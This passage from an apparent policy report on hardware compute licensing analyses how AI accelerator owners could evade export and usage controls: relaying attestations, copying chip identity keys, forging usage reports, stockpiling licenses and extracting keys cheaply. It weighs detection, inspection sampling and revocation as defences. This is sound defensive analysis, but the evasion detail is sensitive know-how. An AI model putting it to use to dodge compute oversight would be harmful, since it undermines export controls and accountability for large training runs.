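Another approach is to make the circuit that signs inseparable from the circuits that compute. The H100's confidential computing mode partly does this. When the protected software on the CPU opens a session with the GPU, they agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, according to Gu and colleagues. Of these, 32 protect data that the GPU's copy engines move in and out. If someone relayed the attestation to one GPU and sent the customer's data to another, the second GPU could not decrypt it.

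This protects a customer from a dishonest cloud company, but does much less for an authorizer. The owner of a licensed chip usually also gives it work, and can read the session keys on the CPU unless the authorizer controls the software there. The owner can also switch the mode off and run the job without encryption.

The protection has gaps even in the intended setting. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of commands between the CPU and the GPU's control processor but left most of their metadata readable. Someone who controlled the server could alter the metadata to repeat, reorder or omit commands. The researchers reported the problem to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the metadata as well.

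For licensing, the link would have to be permanent. The chip would run only work that passed through its meter, and the circuit that signs reports would read the meter directly. Petrie's proposed security blocks similarly spread the license check through the computing circuits. The chip could also sign the answer to a computing challenge internally, without accepting a hash from outside. A genuine chip could then no longer sign for work done elsewhere, but an owner who had copied the key could still sign anything on a laptop.

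### Testing the chip in person

An inspector can remove most of the uncertainty by cutting off the network. The inspector connects test equipment directly to the accelerator, sends a nonce and a computing challenge, and checks the signature and the speed. A laptop fails the speed test, and a relay cannot reach its distant chip unless it has a hidden radio or cable.

As with new chips at the factory, a random sample exposes large frauds but can miss small ones. If 300 of 1,000 chips are missing, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only ten are missing, a sample of 100 still has about a one-in-three chance of including none. The inspector should tell the owner which IDs were picked only when the test is about to start, and the owner should not be able to move chips between racks in the meantime.

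A clone that uses a real accelerator remains the hardest case to detect. The owner could put a smuggled accelerator in chip 12's place and hide on the board a small computer that signs with chip 12's copied key. The answers would be right and on time, so the inspector would have to examine the board and the package.

| Check | Copied key on a laptop | Copied key with another accelerator | Relay to the genuine chip far away |
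|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Timed computing challenge | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Response-time limit | Passes if nearby | Passes if nearby | Fails |
| Key tied to the computing circuits | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test with the network cut off | Fails | Passes unless the inspector finds the substitution | Fails |

A computing challenge and a response-time limit complement each other, but the authorizer should time them separately, because a 15-second limit on the computation leaves more than enough time for a message to go around the world.

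### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia offers data centers a free monitoring service and has begun to adapt it as a check on exports. Reuters (2025) reported on 10 December that the company had built a location feature for its chips. TRT World described it as optional software that would use the chips' confidential computing functions and the communication delay to Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location.

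The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The customer installs an agent on each server, a program that sends data on power, temperature, errors and use to an online service but cannot change the server's settings. Once a day or on demand, the agent also collects signed measurements from each supported GPU, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

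Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. Jacobs also notes that the software cannot disable a GPU. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. Enrollment was still voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

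On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips' identity and location for US Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. In its May announcement, the company mentioned "hundreds of thousands" in its own cloud.

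TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained exactly how the audits will verify location. The method matters because a location that the agent reads from the server's settings is only the owner's claim, whereas a timed reply signed by the GPU would be evidence.

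The usage data has a similar weakness. The agent runs on the owner's server, and Nvidia's list of attestation claims does not include power, temperature or use. Unless the chip signs those figures, an owner could replace the agent with a modified copy that sends false figures alongside a genuine attestation. Publishing the source code helps honest customers check the agent but does not show Nvidia which version an owner is running.

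Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's two newest generations. It monitors H100s but doesn't attest them, although they support attestation. A smuggled GPU of any generation never has to be enrolled, so someone would notice it was missing only by comparing the enrolled GPUs with Nvidia's sales records chip by chip.

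## What a leaked key does to licensing and metering

An emulator with a copied key passes every check that relies on a signature alone. The harm depends on which key it is. A licensing scheme uses several private keys, and most of them never enter a chip:

| Leaked key | What the thief can forge | Chips affected | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's identity key | Usage reports and license requests in that chip's name | One | Revoke the identity, then give the chip a new key or replace it |
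| An identity key shared by a product line | Reports and requests in the name of any chip in the line | The whole line | Revoke the key and give every honest chip a new one |
| A provisioning authority's key | Certificates for any number of chips that don't exist | Every chip the authority has certified, because its certificates are now in doubt | Revoke the authority and recertify chips from a trusted list |
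| The firmware signing key | Firmware that skips the license check or miscounts work | Every chip that accepts the key | Replace the key, which needs the owners' cooperation |
| The authorizer's license key | Licenses for any chip and any amount of work | Every chip that trusts the matching public key | Replace the public key through a firmware update, or replace the chips if the key is part of the circuit |

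### One chip's identity key

A stolen identity key does not make a chip accept a license issued to another chip. If an owner loads chip 12's license into chip 57, chip 57 compares the device ID in the license with its own and rejects the license. A copy of chip 12's private key doesn't help, because the comparison doesn't use it. To get the license accepted, the owner would have to change the device ID inside chip 57.

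The key does help if licenses contain a nonce but no device ID. Suppose chip 57 is a smuggled chip whose owner has copied chip 12's key:

1. Chip 57 starts up and produces a nonce.
2. The owner's laptop puts the nonce into a request in chip 12's name and signs it with chip 12's key.
3. The authorizer finds the signature and certificate valid and signs a license for that nonce.
4. Chip 57 recognizes its own nonce and starts work.

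If the license also contained chip 12's device ID, chip 57 would reject it in step 4.

The thief can also forge chip 12's usage reports. In a scheme that collects reports but never halts chips, a forged report can hide any amount of work. It can hide much less if the chip needs licenses, because the authorizer knows how much work those licenses permit. If the authorizer has issued ten licenses for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles each, and the chip's meter and halting circuit work, chip 12 has run at most 10<sup>16</sup> cycles, regardless of the reported figure. To exceed that limit, the owner must also defeat the halting circuit.

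The owner can still use forged reports to stockpile licenses. Suppose the authorizer issues a new license each week once the chip reports that it has used up the last one, and chip 12 runs only every other week. With the stolen key, the owner can report full use all year and collect 52 licenses while using 26. If the authorizer then cuts the owner off, chip 12 can run for another six months on the 26 left over.

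### A key shared by many chips

When machines share a key, extracting it from one of them compromises them all. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network whose validating machines all held the same master key. They obtained the key by attacking one machine, and could then read the whole network's confidential data.

Android phones have had a similar problem. A phone can attest to an app, such as a bank's, that its hardware and software are genuine. Google (2019) required makers of devices with Android 8.0 or later to install a "batch attestation key" that many devices shared, because apps could use a key unique to one phone to track it.

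Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys, and copies went on sale. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, revoking a shared key can cut off every honest phone that uses it, while leaving it valid lets the fraud continue. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it, but also considers how many devices the revocation would affect, according to its *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*.

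A-SIT Plus, which develops software for checking attestations, thinks leaked keys are poorly suited to mass fraud. Google tends to notice a key once many people use it, so criminals would need a steady supply of new ones. The keys are more useful to someone who controls the device and limits their reuse. A chip owner fits that description quite well, and can copy a key for private use without offering it on a market where the manufacturer might find it.

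Google (2022) announced a replacement for factory-installed private keys. The factory reads out only a public key, and the phone later downloads short-lived certificates. Google originally planned to require this method in Android 13, but under its current guidance, new devices support only this method starting with Android 16. Google can now revoke a single phone's key.

AI chips need unique keys, but short-lived certificates would be less help because a thief who had copied a chip's permanent key could renew its certificates as easily as the chip could.

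### The provisioning authority's key

With a provisioning authority's key, a thief can sign any number of unbacked certificates without opening a single chip.

Revoking the authority stops this but also invalidates the certificates it issued to genuine chips. If the manufacturer published a list of certified keys before the theft, the authorizer can keep accepting those and reject the rest. Without such a list, someone would have to examine and recertify chips already in their owners' buildings.

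The chips also have to be able to use new certificates. Google introduced a new root key for Android attestation in February 2026 to improve security, not in response to any announced theft. Older phones with factory-installed keys could not switch and still depend on the old root.

### The firmware signing key

A chip owner with the manufacturer's firmware signing key can load firmware that doesn't check for a license. Petrie points out that an attacker doesn't need to steal the key. They could persuade an employee to add a backdoor or produce a modified version that the manufacturer then signs.

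A flaw in the signature check can have the same effect. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside its processors. That weakness made it possible to load malicious microcode.

Other software also depends on such keys. IT Brew's *Danger of leaked platform certificates raises questions about security for Android phones* (2023) reports that in 2022 a Google researcher identified at least ten leaked Android platform certificates that criminals had used to sign malware. Phones gave the malware system-wide permissions. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) finds that poor management of app signing keys is widespread. A chip maker probably guards its firmware key better than the average app developer does, but it also faces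 more capable thieves.

On a chip that measures its firmware, the hash in the next report would still reveal the altered version. The manufacturer should sign its list of approved hashes with a separate key, or the thief could add the new hash to the list. Measurement doesn't help with smuggled chips, which never report. To hide the change on a declared chip, the owner would also need the chip's identity key, so that a laptop could send normal reports while the chip ran unlicensed.

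Recovering from a stolen firmware-signing key depends on the chip owner's cooperation. Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, lists "key revocation" among the H100's startup protections, so Nvidia may be able to make the chip reject firmware signed with the stolen key. The authorizer could refuse new licenses to any chip that doesn't attest that it has installed this change. But a chip running altered firmware doesn't need licenses, so refusing them wouldn't pressure its owner to install the change.

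### The authorizer's license key

The license key is the most valuable key to a chip's owner, because forged licenses work on unmodified chips. A single forged license for 10<sup>20</sup> cycles would run a chip for more than 1,800 years. If the chip rejected implausibly large allowances, the thief would just have to write more licenses.

In Petrie's 2024 design, the matching public key is part of the firmware, so an update can replace it, but owners with forged licenses have no reason to install the update. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it.

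That makes prevention more important. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each license and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided into 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them.

The authorizer must also avoid losing the key. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop when their last licenses ran out and could never start again. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another target for thieves.

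### Stolen identities for a large training run

US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose an accelerator can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly an H100's speed, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The run would then take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds

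or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 29,000 chips.

Now suppose all 29,000 chips are smuggled, and licenses contain nonces but no device IDs. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, the chips need about 425,000 licenses for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles each. If the authorizer doesn't limit how many licenses one identity can claim, a single stolen key can request all of them, at a rate of one every 20 seconds. A real chip would take about a week to use up one license, but the authorizer will notice the excess only if it counts the licenses each identity claims.

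The number of stolen identities needed depends on the limit:

| Limit for each identity | Stolen identities needed |
|---|---|
| One chip's worth of licenses | About 29,000 |
| Two chips' worth | About 14,500 |
| Ten chips' worth | About 2,900 |
| No limit | 1 |

Under the strictest limit, the 29,000 genuine chips also have to sit idle, because their licenses would count toward the same limit. The theft then moves computing from declared chips to smuggled ones without adding any. Broken chips are the exception, because an owner who copies a failed chip's key and doesn't report the failure can use an allowance that would otherwise be wasted.

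Licensing withstands leaked keys better than another proposed control, a limit on how many chips can be connected to each other. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could get around such a limit by splitting a training run between supposedly separate clusters and using a few compromised chips to pass results between them. If the limit were 1,000 chips per cluster, 29 clusters could share the run with perhaps one or two compromised chips each. Under a licensing scheme with a strict limit per identity, the owner would have to steal a key for every smuggled chip.

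### What a key costs and what it is worth

Stealing 29,000 keys makes sense only if each costs less than it is worth. Let *F* be the amount an attacker spends once on research and equipment, *N* the number of keys obtained, *a* the cost of each attempt, and *p* the share of attempts that succeed. The average cost of a key is then

*F* ÷ *N* + *a* ÷ *p*

A smuggled accelerator that requires a license is nearly worthless without one. If a working accelerator is worth *V*, and one identity can claim licenses for *k* accelerators, a stolen key is worth up to *k* × *V*. If *V* is $30,000, an attacker breaks even by spending $30,000 per key when *k* is 1, or $300,000 when *k* is 10.

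Public estimates of the cost of extracting a key are rough. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips with an AI model built into their circuits, estimates that equipment for physical reverse engineering costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. If extracting one key took five days at the higher rate and ruined a $30,000 chip, it would cost $80,000. If half the attempts failed, the average cost per extracted key would be $160,000.

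*The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, assumes that extracting a key from a secure element, a small chip that protects keys, costs about $100,000 per device. It argues that attackers could not afford to do this to thousands of devices. It puts the total at "tens of millions", but at $100,000 each, even 1,000 devices would cost $100 million. It also concedes that a state might pay $100,000 to attack one important target.

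These figures are assumptions, not measurements, and such assumptions can be very wrong. Earlier work had put the equipment for a type of attack on server processors at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000.

For the owner of 29,000 chips, however, that difference hardly matters. Spread over 29,000 keys, $170,000 comes to about $6 each. What matters more is how long each chip takes and whether it survives. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives a time of about 15 minutes for the *TEE.fail* attack. If a similar attack existed for accelerators, and a technician cost $100 an hour, each key would cost about $25. The table compares these cases:

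| Type of attack | Cost per key | Cost of 29,000 keys | Pays if each key licenses one $30,000 chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days in a rented laboratory, chip ruined | $80,000 | $2.3 billion | No |
| *The Birthmark Standard*'s assumption | $100,000 | $2.9 billion | No |
| $100 million of research, then 15 minutes per chip | About $3,500 | $101 million | Yes |
| A known method that takes 15 minutes per chip | About $25 | $0.7 million | Yes |

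The main threat Petrie considers, a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, could not afford either of the first two attacks at this scale. The laboratory work would also take 145,000 days, so finishing within a year would require about 400 laboratories. The project could easily afford the third attack. A manufacturer protecting identity keys should therefore worry more about the price of extracting each later key than about the price of extracting the first.

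The break-even point is also higher for buyers who cannot get chips legally. If such a buyer would pay $90,000 for a working accelerator, the laboratory attack becomes profitable, provided nearly every attempt succeeds. A state that needs a secret training run may not consider the cost per chip at all.

### Published extractions

Several teams have shown that manufacturers' protections can fail when someone has the hardware in hand:

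- Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from recent Intel Xeon server processors that still had Intel's highest trust status, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope.
- The same team extracted signing keys from protected software on AMD's EPYC server processors, and AMD also considers the attack out of scope.
- Two other attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, put attestation keys in older Xeon processors at risk, as Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* acknowledges, and Intel's response was the same.

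The leaked Android keys are a different case because many came from badly protected manufacturing files rather than attacks on the hardware. Google revoked them.

None of these keys came from an AI accelerator. When Chuang and colleagues tested Nvidia's confidential computing, they presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, while their workload ran without protection. The weak point was the processor next to the GPU, which is a problem for any licensing scheme that relies on that processor. The test doesn't show that anyone can extract an H100's identity key.

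Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the processors do. According to Chuang and colleagues, some users have responded by accepting only machines in secure cloud facilities, or only particular processors they know are in safe places. An authorizer could likewise license only chips in data centers it has inspected, but per-chip keys are supposed to make licensing work in places nobody inspects.

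### Are advanced chips harder to attack?

Petrie is optimistic, arguing that AI chips have circuits too fine for the most common editing tools. O'Gara and colleagues agree that smaller features, more metal layers and more complex packaging can make a particular circuit harder to find and reach. But they note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can image and alter chips, are becoming cheaper. Methods for inferring secrets from a chip's physical behavior are also improving, partly through machine learning.

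Fine circuits protect a license check better than they protect a key. To disable Petrie's security blocks, an attacker would have to make thousands of precise changes to every chip. A key thief only has to learn a few hundred bits and doesn't need to leave the chip altered. Chuang and colleagues' attack succeeded on modern, high-end processors despite their fine circuits.

The advantage of small features may not last either. Chip makers need to inspect and repair their own prototypes, so each new generation of circuits creates demand for tools that can work on it, and O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers can use the same techniques. A chip sold today may have to keep its key secret for five years or more while those tools improve. Small features probably delay attackers who open the chip, but they are a weak reason to trust its key.

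*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about on-chip mechanisms in general. It argues that they will probably have irreparable flaws without a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. Better security might delay the whole chip, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to avoid it. It also notes that leading AI chips lack a dedicated hardware security module.

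It suggests moving verification to separate hardware designed for security alone. An identity key would be easier to protect there, but it would identify that hardware and not the accelerator, as with the controllers on Nvidia's Ampere boards.

### Protection that responds to tampering

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-resistant if attacking it costs more than some attackers can afford, and tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker could succeed. By that definition, a chip whose key costs $80,000 to extract is tamper-resistant. Whether that resistance is enough depends on what the authorizer lets each identity claim.

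A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for instance by erasing its keys, as some commercial hardware security modules already do. This suits identity keys well because the secret disappears before a thief can copy it. But if the device erases only the identity key, the accelerator can still compute without identifying itself, which some owners want. The device should also erase a key that the chip needs to start, an option that O'Gara and colleagues discuss.

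False alarms would then be expensive. If each chip had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each year, a cluster of 29,000 chips would lose about 29 a year. The authorizer could not remotely distinguish those chips from ones whose owner had tried to extract a key and failed.

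## Finding duplicate identities and revoking them

A copied key can be detected over time because the devices that share it keep separate records, and those records diverge. A single message is not enough to show that its signing key has been copied.

Banks can detect copied payment cards by checking transaction counts. A chip card counts its transactions and sends the count to the bank with each one. If a criminal copies a card after transaction 57, the card and its copy will both produce a transaction 58, and the bank will see the same number twice. Similarly, a SIM card that seems to be in two cities at once may have been copied. In both cases, the honest holder helps expose the copy by continuing to use the original and disputing charges they didn't make.

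### A token that changes at every contact

A random token works better than a count because a thief cannot predict the next one. In *Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning*, Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues (2009) tested random tokens on RFID tags, the cheap labels that shops and warehouses read by radio. At each scan, a central computer compares the random number on the tag with its own record, then has the scanner write a new number to the tag.

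An authorizer could do the same with AI chips by sending a new token after each usage report and requiring it in the next one. Suppose chip 12 belongs to an honest company, and on 3 June a thief copies its key and its current token:

| Date | Device reporting | Token in the report | Token on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Chip 12 | 7b21… | 7b21… | Accepted, new token e05c… |
| 8 June | Clone | e05c… | e05c… | Accepted, new token 49fa… |
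| 9 June | Chip 12 | e05c… | 49fa… | Conflict |

The clone passes on 8 June because it reports before chip 12 does. Only the clone then has the new token, so chip 12's next report exposes the copying. The authorizer also learns roughly when the copying happened, because the clone must have obtained e05c… between 1 and 8 June. If each report already contains a hash of the previous one, that hash can serve as the token.

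The clone would have failed on its first attempt if chip 12 had reported first, and nobody would have noticed it if chip 12 had never reported again. Lehtonen and colleagues used a building's access-card records to estimate how often each case would occur. A cloned card used two hours after copying would have had a 41% chance of raising an alarm immediately, and one used after 24 hours would have had a 72% chance. Nearly all clones would have raised an alarm eventually, because 99.15% of cards were scanned again.

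An alarm shows that two devices share an identity, but not which is the original. Someone has to find both and examine them.

### When the owner has both devices

In compute licensing, the owner can control the original chip and all its copies, and so can prevent conflicting reports. The simplest way is to let only one of them report. For example, the owner copies chip 12's key to a laptop, which then signs every report and license request in chip 12's name. Chip 12 keeps computing but never signs anything, and the authorizer receives an unbroken series of correct tokens.

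The owner can also let several devices report, as long as they share a record of the latest token for each identity. A small file is enough, and each device reads it before it signs.

Zanetti, Capkun and Juels describe "blind zones" in RFID-tracked supply chains, which are stretches without tag readings where criminals can slip in counterfeit goods with cloned tags. The owner's whole data center is a blind zone to an authorizer. In the researchers' method for supply chains, readers along the route write random values to the tags.

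Conflict checks are still worthwhile because they add only a few bytes to each report and catch people who use the same key without coordinating. For example, a corrupt factory employee might sell copies of keys whose chips went to honest companies, or sell one key to two buyers. The authorizer should also retire the identity of every scrapped chip immediately, because a clone of a chip that no longer reports will never cause a conflict.

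### A ceiling for each identity

Consistent records do not help an owner get more work out of one identity than one chip could do, if the authorizer enforces that limit. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can perform at most

10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day

If the requests made under one identity exceed a single chip's allowance, either something is wrong with the meter or more than one device is using the identity. Copies whose combined requests stay within that allowance go unnoticed, but they have to share it.

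The unit a license is measured in affects how much of it chips can share. Chips seldom run at full speed during AI training. If 1,000 declared chips run at 40% of their peak, they use only 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> of the 8.64 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations allowed each day. If licenses don't name a device, the remaining operations would be enough for 1,500 smuggled chips running at the same rate.

A ceiling on clock cycles leaves much less allowance unused, because a chip also uses cycles while it waits for data. If the ceiling assumes an H100's maximum of 1.755 billion cycles a second and the chips average 1.7 billion, the unused allowance of 1,000 busy chips would run only about 32 more chips. Idle chips leave more unused, so the authorizer should lower the ceiling for any chip that its owner has declared as a spare. Unused allowance should also expire so that owners can't save it up.

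### Challenging every chip at once

The authorizer can also send a timed computing challenge to all declared chips simultaneously, which tests how many accelerators are working, not just how many keys exist. This matters most when a company has several sites.

Suppose a company has declared 1,000 chips at each of three sites but has secretly sold 1,000 of the 3,000. If the authorizer tests one site a day, the 2,000 remaining chips can do that site's computations over the network, and all three sites pass. If it tests them together with a problem that takes one chip 10 seconds, the 2,000 chips need

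10 × 3,000 ÷ 2,000 = 15 seconds

and miss an 11-second limit.

Testing all companies at once would also stop them from lending each other chips, because every declared chip would be busy, but undeclared chips could still help them cheat. Sites with no network connection cannot take part, so they have to rely on inspectors.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector who picks chips at random does not have to see them all. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and the inspector asks for *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is

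*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

and the number of inspections needed for a given *P* is

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

With 1% missing and a target of 95%, this gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so about 300 inspections are enough.

| Share of chips missing | Inspections for a 95% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

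The number of inspections needed to detect a given fraction of missing chips hardly depends on the size of the fleet, unless the fleet is small. Small fleets need fewer because the inspector never picks the same chip twice, so 258 inspections are enough if 10 of 1,000 chips are missing. But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a large training run. To detect 1,000 missing chips in a million, an authorizer needs about 3,000 inspections.

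Inspectors can spread the work out. Inspecting 25 chips a month adds up to 300 in a year, provided the missing chips stay missing. Even one month's inspections may deter a company. Lehtonen and colleagues give a formula for a cheat's expected profit:

*E* = (1 − *p*)(*L* − *B*) − *pq*(*F* + *B*)

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *q* the chance of punishment after detection, *L* the gain, *B* the cost of breaking the protection and *F* the penalty. Suppose a company gains $900,000 by selling 1% of its chips and spends $100,000 copying their keys. Inspecting 25 chips gives a 22% chance of detection. If punishment is certain, a penalty of about $2.7 million reduces the expected profit to zero. The calculation does not apply to a state that nobody can fine.

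Finding a chip in its rack does not show that its key hasn't been copied. The inspector should also have the chip sign its counters during the visit, then compare them with the reports the authorizer has received. If a laptop using a copied key has reported 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles for chip 12, and chip 12's work counter reads 9 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the records conflict. To avoid this conflict, the owner would also have to tamper with the counter.

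Samples cover only declared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding hidden data centers as a separate problem, which whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies can all help solve.

### Revocation lists and status checks

Once the authorizer is convinced that a key has been copied, it should stop accepting that key. If several parties check the chip's signatures, they all need to know about the revocation.

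The first Android attestation certificates each contained the address of a conventional revocation list, but Barnes and Willden (2019) write in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that this system and its online equivalent were not flexible enough. Google replaced them with one list, published at a single web address, that covers all Android attestation keys. It includes only certificates with a problem, identified by serial number and marked as either "revoked", which is permanent, or "suspended", which is temporary. An entry can also include a reason, such as a leaked key or a software flaw.

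Google finds leaked keys by analyzing attestations in use, searching social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from security researchers. A chip owner who uses a copied key privately would avoid the public searches and the researchers' reports. Analyzing attestations depends on noticing unusual use, so the owner can avoid detection there too by staying below the ceiling.

A revocation list for AI chips would be small. If a million chips had 16-byte serial numbers and the manufacturer revoked 1% of them, the revoked serial numbers would take up 160 kilobytes.

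Nvidia instead runs a service that reports the status of individual certificates. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, the service opened for H100s in July 2023 and added the switches that connect them in August 2024. The sample response in Nvidia's documentation, for a certificate on reference values, is valid for 24 hours. A verifier that reused such a response could accept a key for up to a day after its revocation. Including a nonce in the request prevents this, but the nonce is optional, and the sample request doesn't include one.

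Nvidia also allows for temporary revocation. Its verifier adds a warning when the revocation reason is "CERT_HOLD", the code for a certificate on hold. For other revocations, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using the device or software and replace it.

Revoking a GPU's certificate doesn't switch the GPU off, and an owner who never checks the certificate's status can ignore the revocation. Licensing gives revocation more force because a chip whose owner can't get another license stops when its current one runs out. If the authorizer needs four days to revoke a leaked key, and the chip loads a week-long license just before the revocation, the chip can run for another 11 days.

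### Short-lived certificates and new keys

If certificates expire quickly, the issuer can stop renewing bad ones instead of distributing a list of them. Newer Android phones work this way, and Google (2022) wrote that one aim was to make it easier to restore trust in a device after someone finds a vulnerability. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* explains that under the old system, repairing a phone with a compromised key required the manufacturer's help.

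Compute licenses expire, so they already provide much of the benefit of short-lived certificates. The certificates would mainly help other parties that check a chip's identity, such as cloud customers.

The authorizer does not have to revoke a chip's identity when a firmware bug has leaked only a key derived from its root secret. The chip then gets a new key along with the corrected firmware:

1. The manufacturer releases the corrected firmware, and the authorizer sets a deadline, say 30 days.
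2. The owner installs it, which gives the chip a new signing key that the thief cannot compute.
3. The chip uses the new key to sign a nonce from the authorizer.
4. The authorizer records the new key and rejects the old one.
5. After the deadline, chips that still use the old firmware get no more licenses.

Until step 4, the thief can still sign with the old key. The authorizer could shorten licenses during that time to encourage owners to update quickly.

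### When a whole product line is compromised

Suppose someone finds a cheap way to read the root secret of any chip in a product line of a million, and no firmware update can fix the leak. Revoking the whole line would stop every honest owner's chips within a week or so, and replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. If the authorizer did nothing, it could no longer trust those chips' signatures.

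Google has to make this choice whenever many phones share a leaked key, and it usually waits to revoke the key if it can securely give the phones new ones. A-SIT Plus says services can also keep their own revocation lists, so a bank could reject a leaked key before Google does. Different authorizers could likewise set different limits for a compromised line of chips.

A gradual withdrawal seems the best choice for a chip line this large. The authorizer could keep licensing chips at sites it inspects, apply strict limits everywhere else, and announce a date after which it will accept only newer models. The risk is lower if every license names a device ID that the owner cannot change, because stolen identity keys alone then do not let smuggled chips run. To track usage, the authorizer would have to rely on inspections and other outside evidence instead of the chips' reports.

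### Sites with no network connection

At an air-gapped site, which has no outside network connection, revocation is simplest when the authorizer does all the checking elsewhere. The owner carries signed requests out and licenses back in. The authorizer issues no licenses to revoked chips, so the site doesn't need a revocation list.

It does need one if equipment on the site checks the chips, such as a sealed device that issues licenses locally. Even the local version of Intel's GPU verifier gets certificate status and reference values from Nvidia. For customers that cannot connect, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of this data on the premises and requires an agreement with Nvidia.

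The owner delivers updates to the revocation list and might withhold one that names its own chips. A signature on the list does not prevent this, because an old list still has a valid signature. The sealed device should refuse to issue licenses once its list is more than, say, 30 days old. It also needs a clock that the owner can't set back and a monotonic counter for the list's version number.

Android has a comparable rule for devices that are offline. According to Chan, in *Store certificate revocation status locally*, a device can skip the revocation check in any of these cases:

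- Every certificate in the chain is less than about 32 days old.
- The last certificate in the chain is that new, and the others are less than 72 days old.
- The device has checked every certificate in the past 30 days and found none revoked.

Under the last of these, a revoked certificate could still be accepted for up to 30 days, which would allow about four more weeks of work under a compute license. An authorizer could require weekly updates from sites it trusts less, since a 160-kilobyte list is easy to bring in.

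### The cost of a mistake

Revoking an honest owner's chip can cost far more than that chip's work is worth. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and if one stops, the rest may have to wait. Suppose 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, and it takes half an hour to bring in a spare and restart from the last saved state. One false revocation then costs

10,000 × 0.5 × $2 = $10,000

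If the authorizer mistakenly suspended all 10,000 chips for three days, the cost would be $1.44 million.

A copied key under a strict ceiling yields at most one chip's work, worth $48 a day at the same price. One false revocation therefore costs as much as leaving a copy in use for about 200 days. A copy does more harm than this comparison suggests if it serves a buyer who is barred from having such chips, but the comparison still favors investigating a single suspicious chip before revoking its key. The authorizer has more reason to act quickly if 300 chips look suspicious at once.

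False alarms may also be common. Lehtonen and colleagues describe a system that looked for unusual patterns in the use of access cards. It caught 76% of clones but flagged 8% of genuine activity. If clones account for 1% of activity, the system produces about ten false alarms for every clone it catches. An authorizer that looked for odd patterns in usage reports could have a similar problem, so an odd pattern should lead to an inspection rather than a revocation.

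A competitor with a copy of chip 12's key could also cause a conflict on purpose by sending one report in the chip's name, so that the real chip's next report contains an old token. If the authorizer suspended chips automatically after a conflict, the competitor could use a few stolen keys to stop a training run.

An appeal could work in stages:

1. The authorizer tells the owner which chip is in doubt and why. It keeps issuing licenses, but for one day at a time. A chip that burns a fuse for each license can afford only a few weeks of this.
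2. The owner has two weeks to update the software and attest again. This would have cleared the H100-family GPUs that failed attestation after a memory repair, because Nvidia fixed the problem with a new driver.
3. If the doubt remains, an inspector tests the chip with the network cut off, compares its counters with the reports and looks for signs of tampering.
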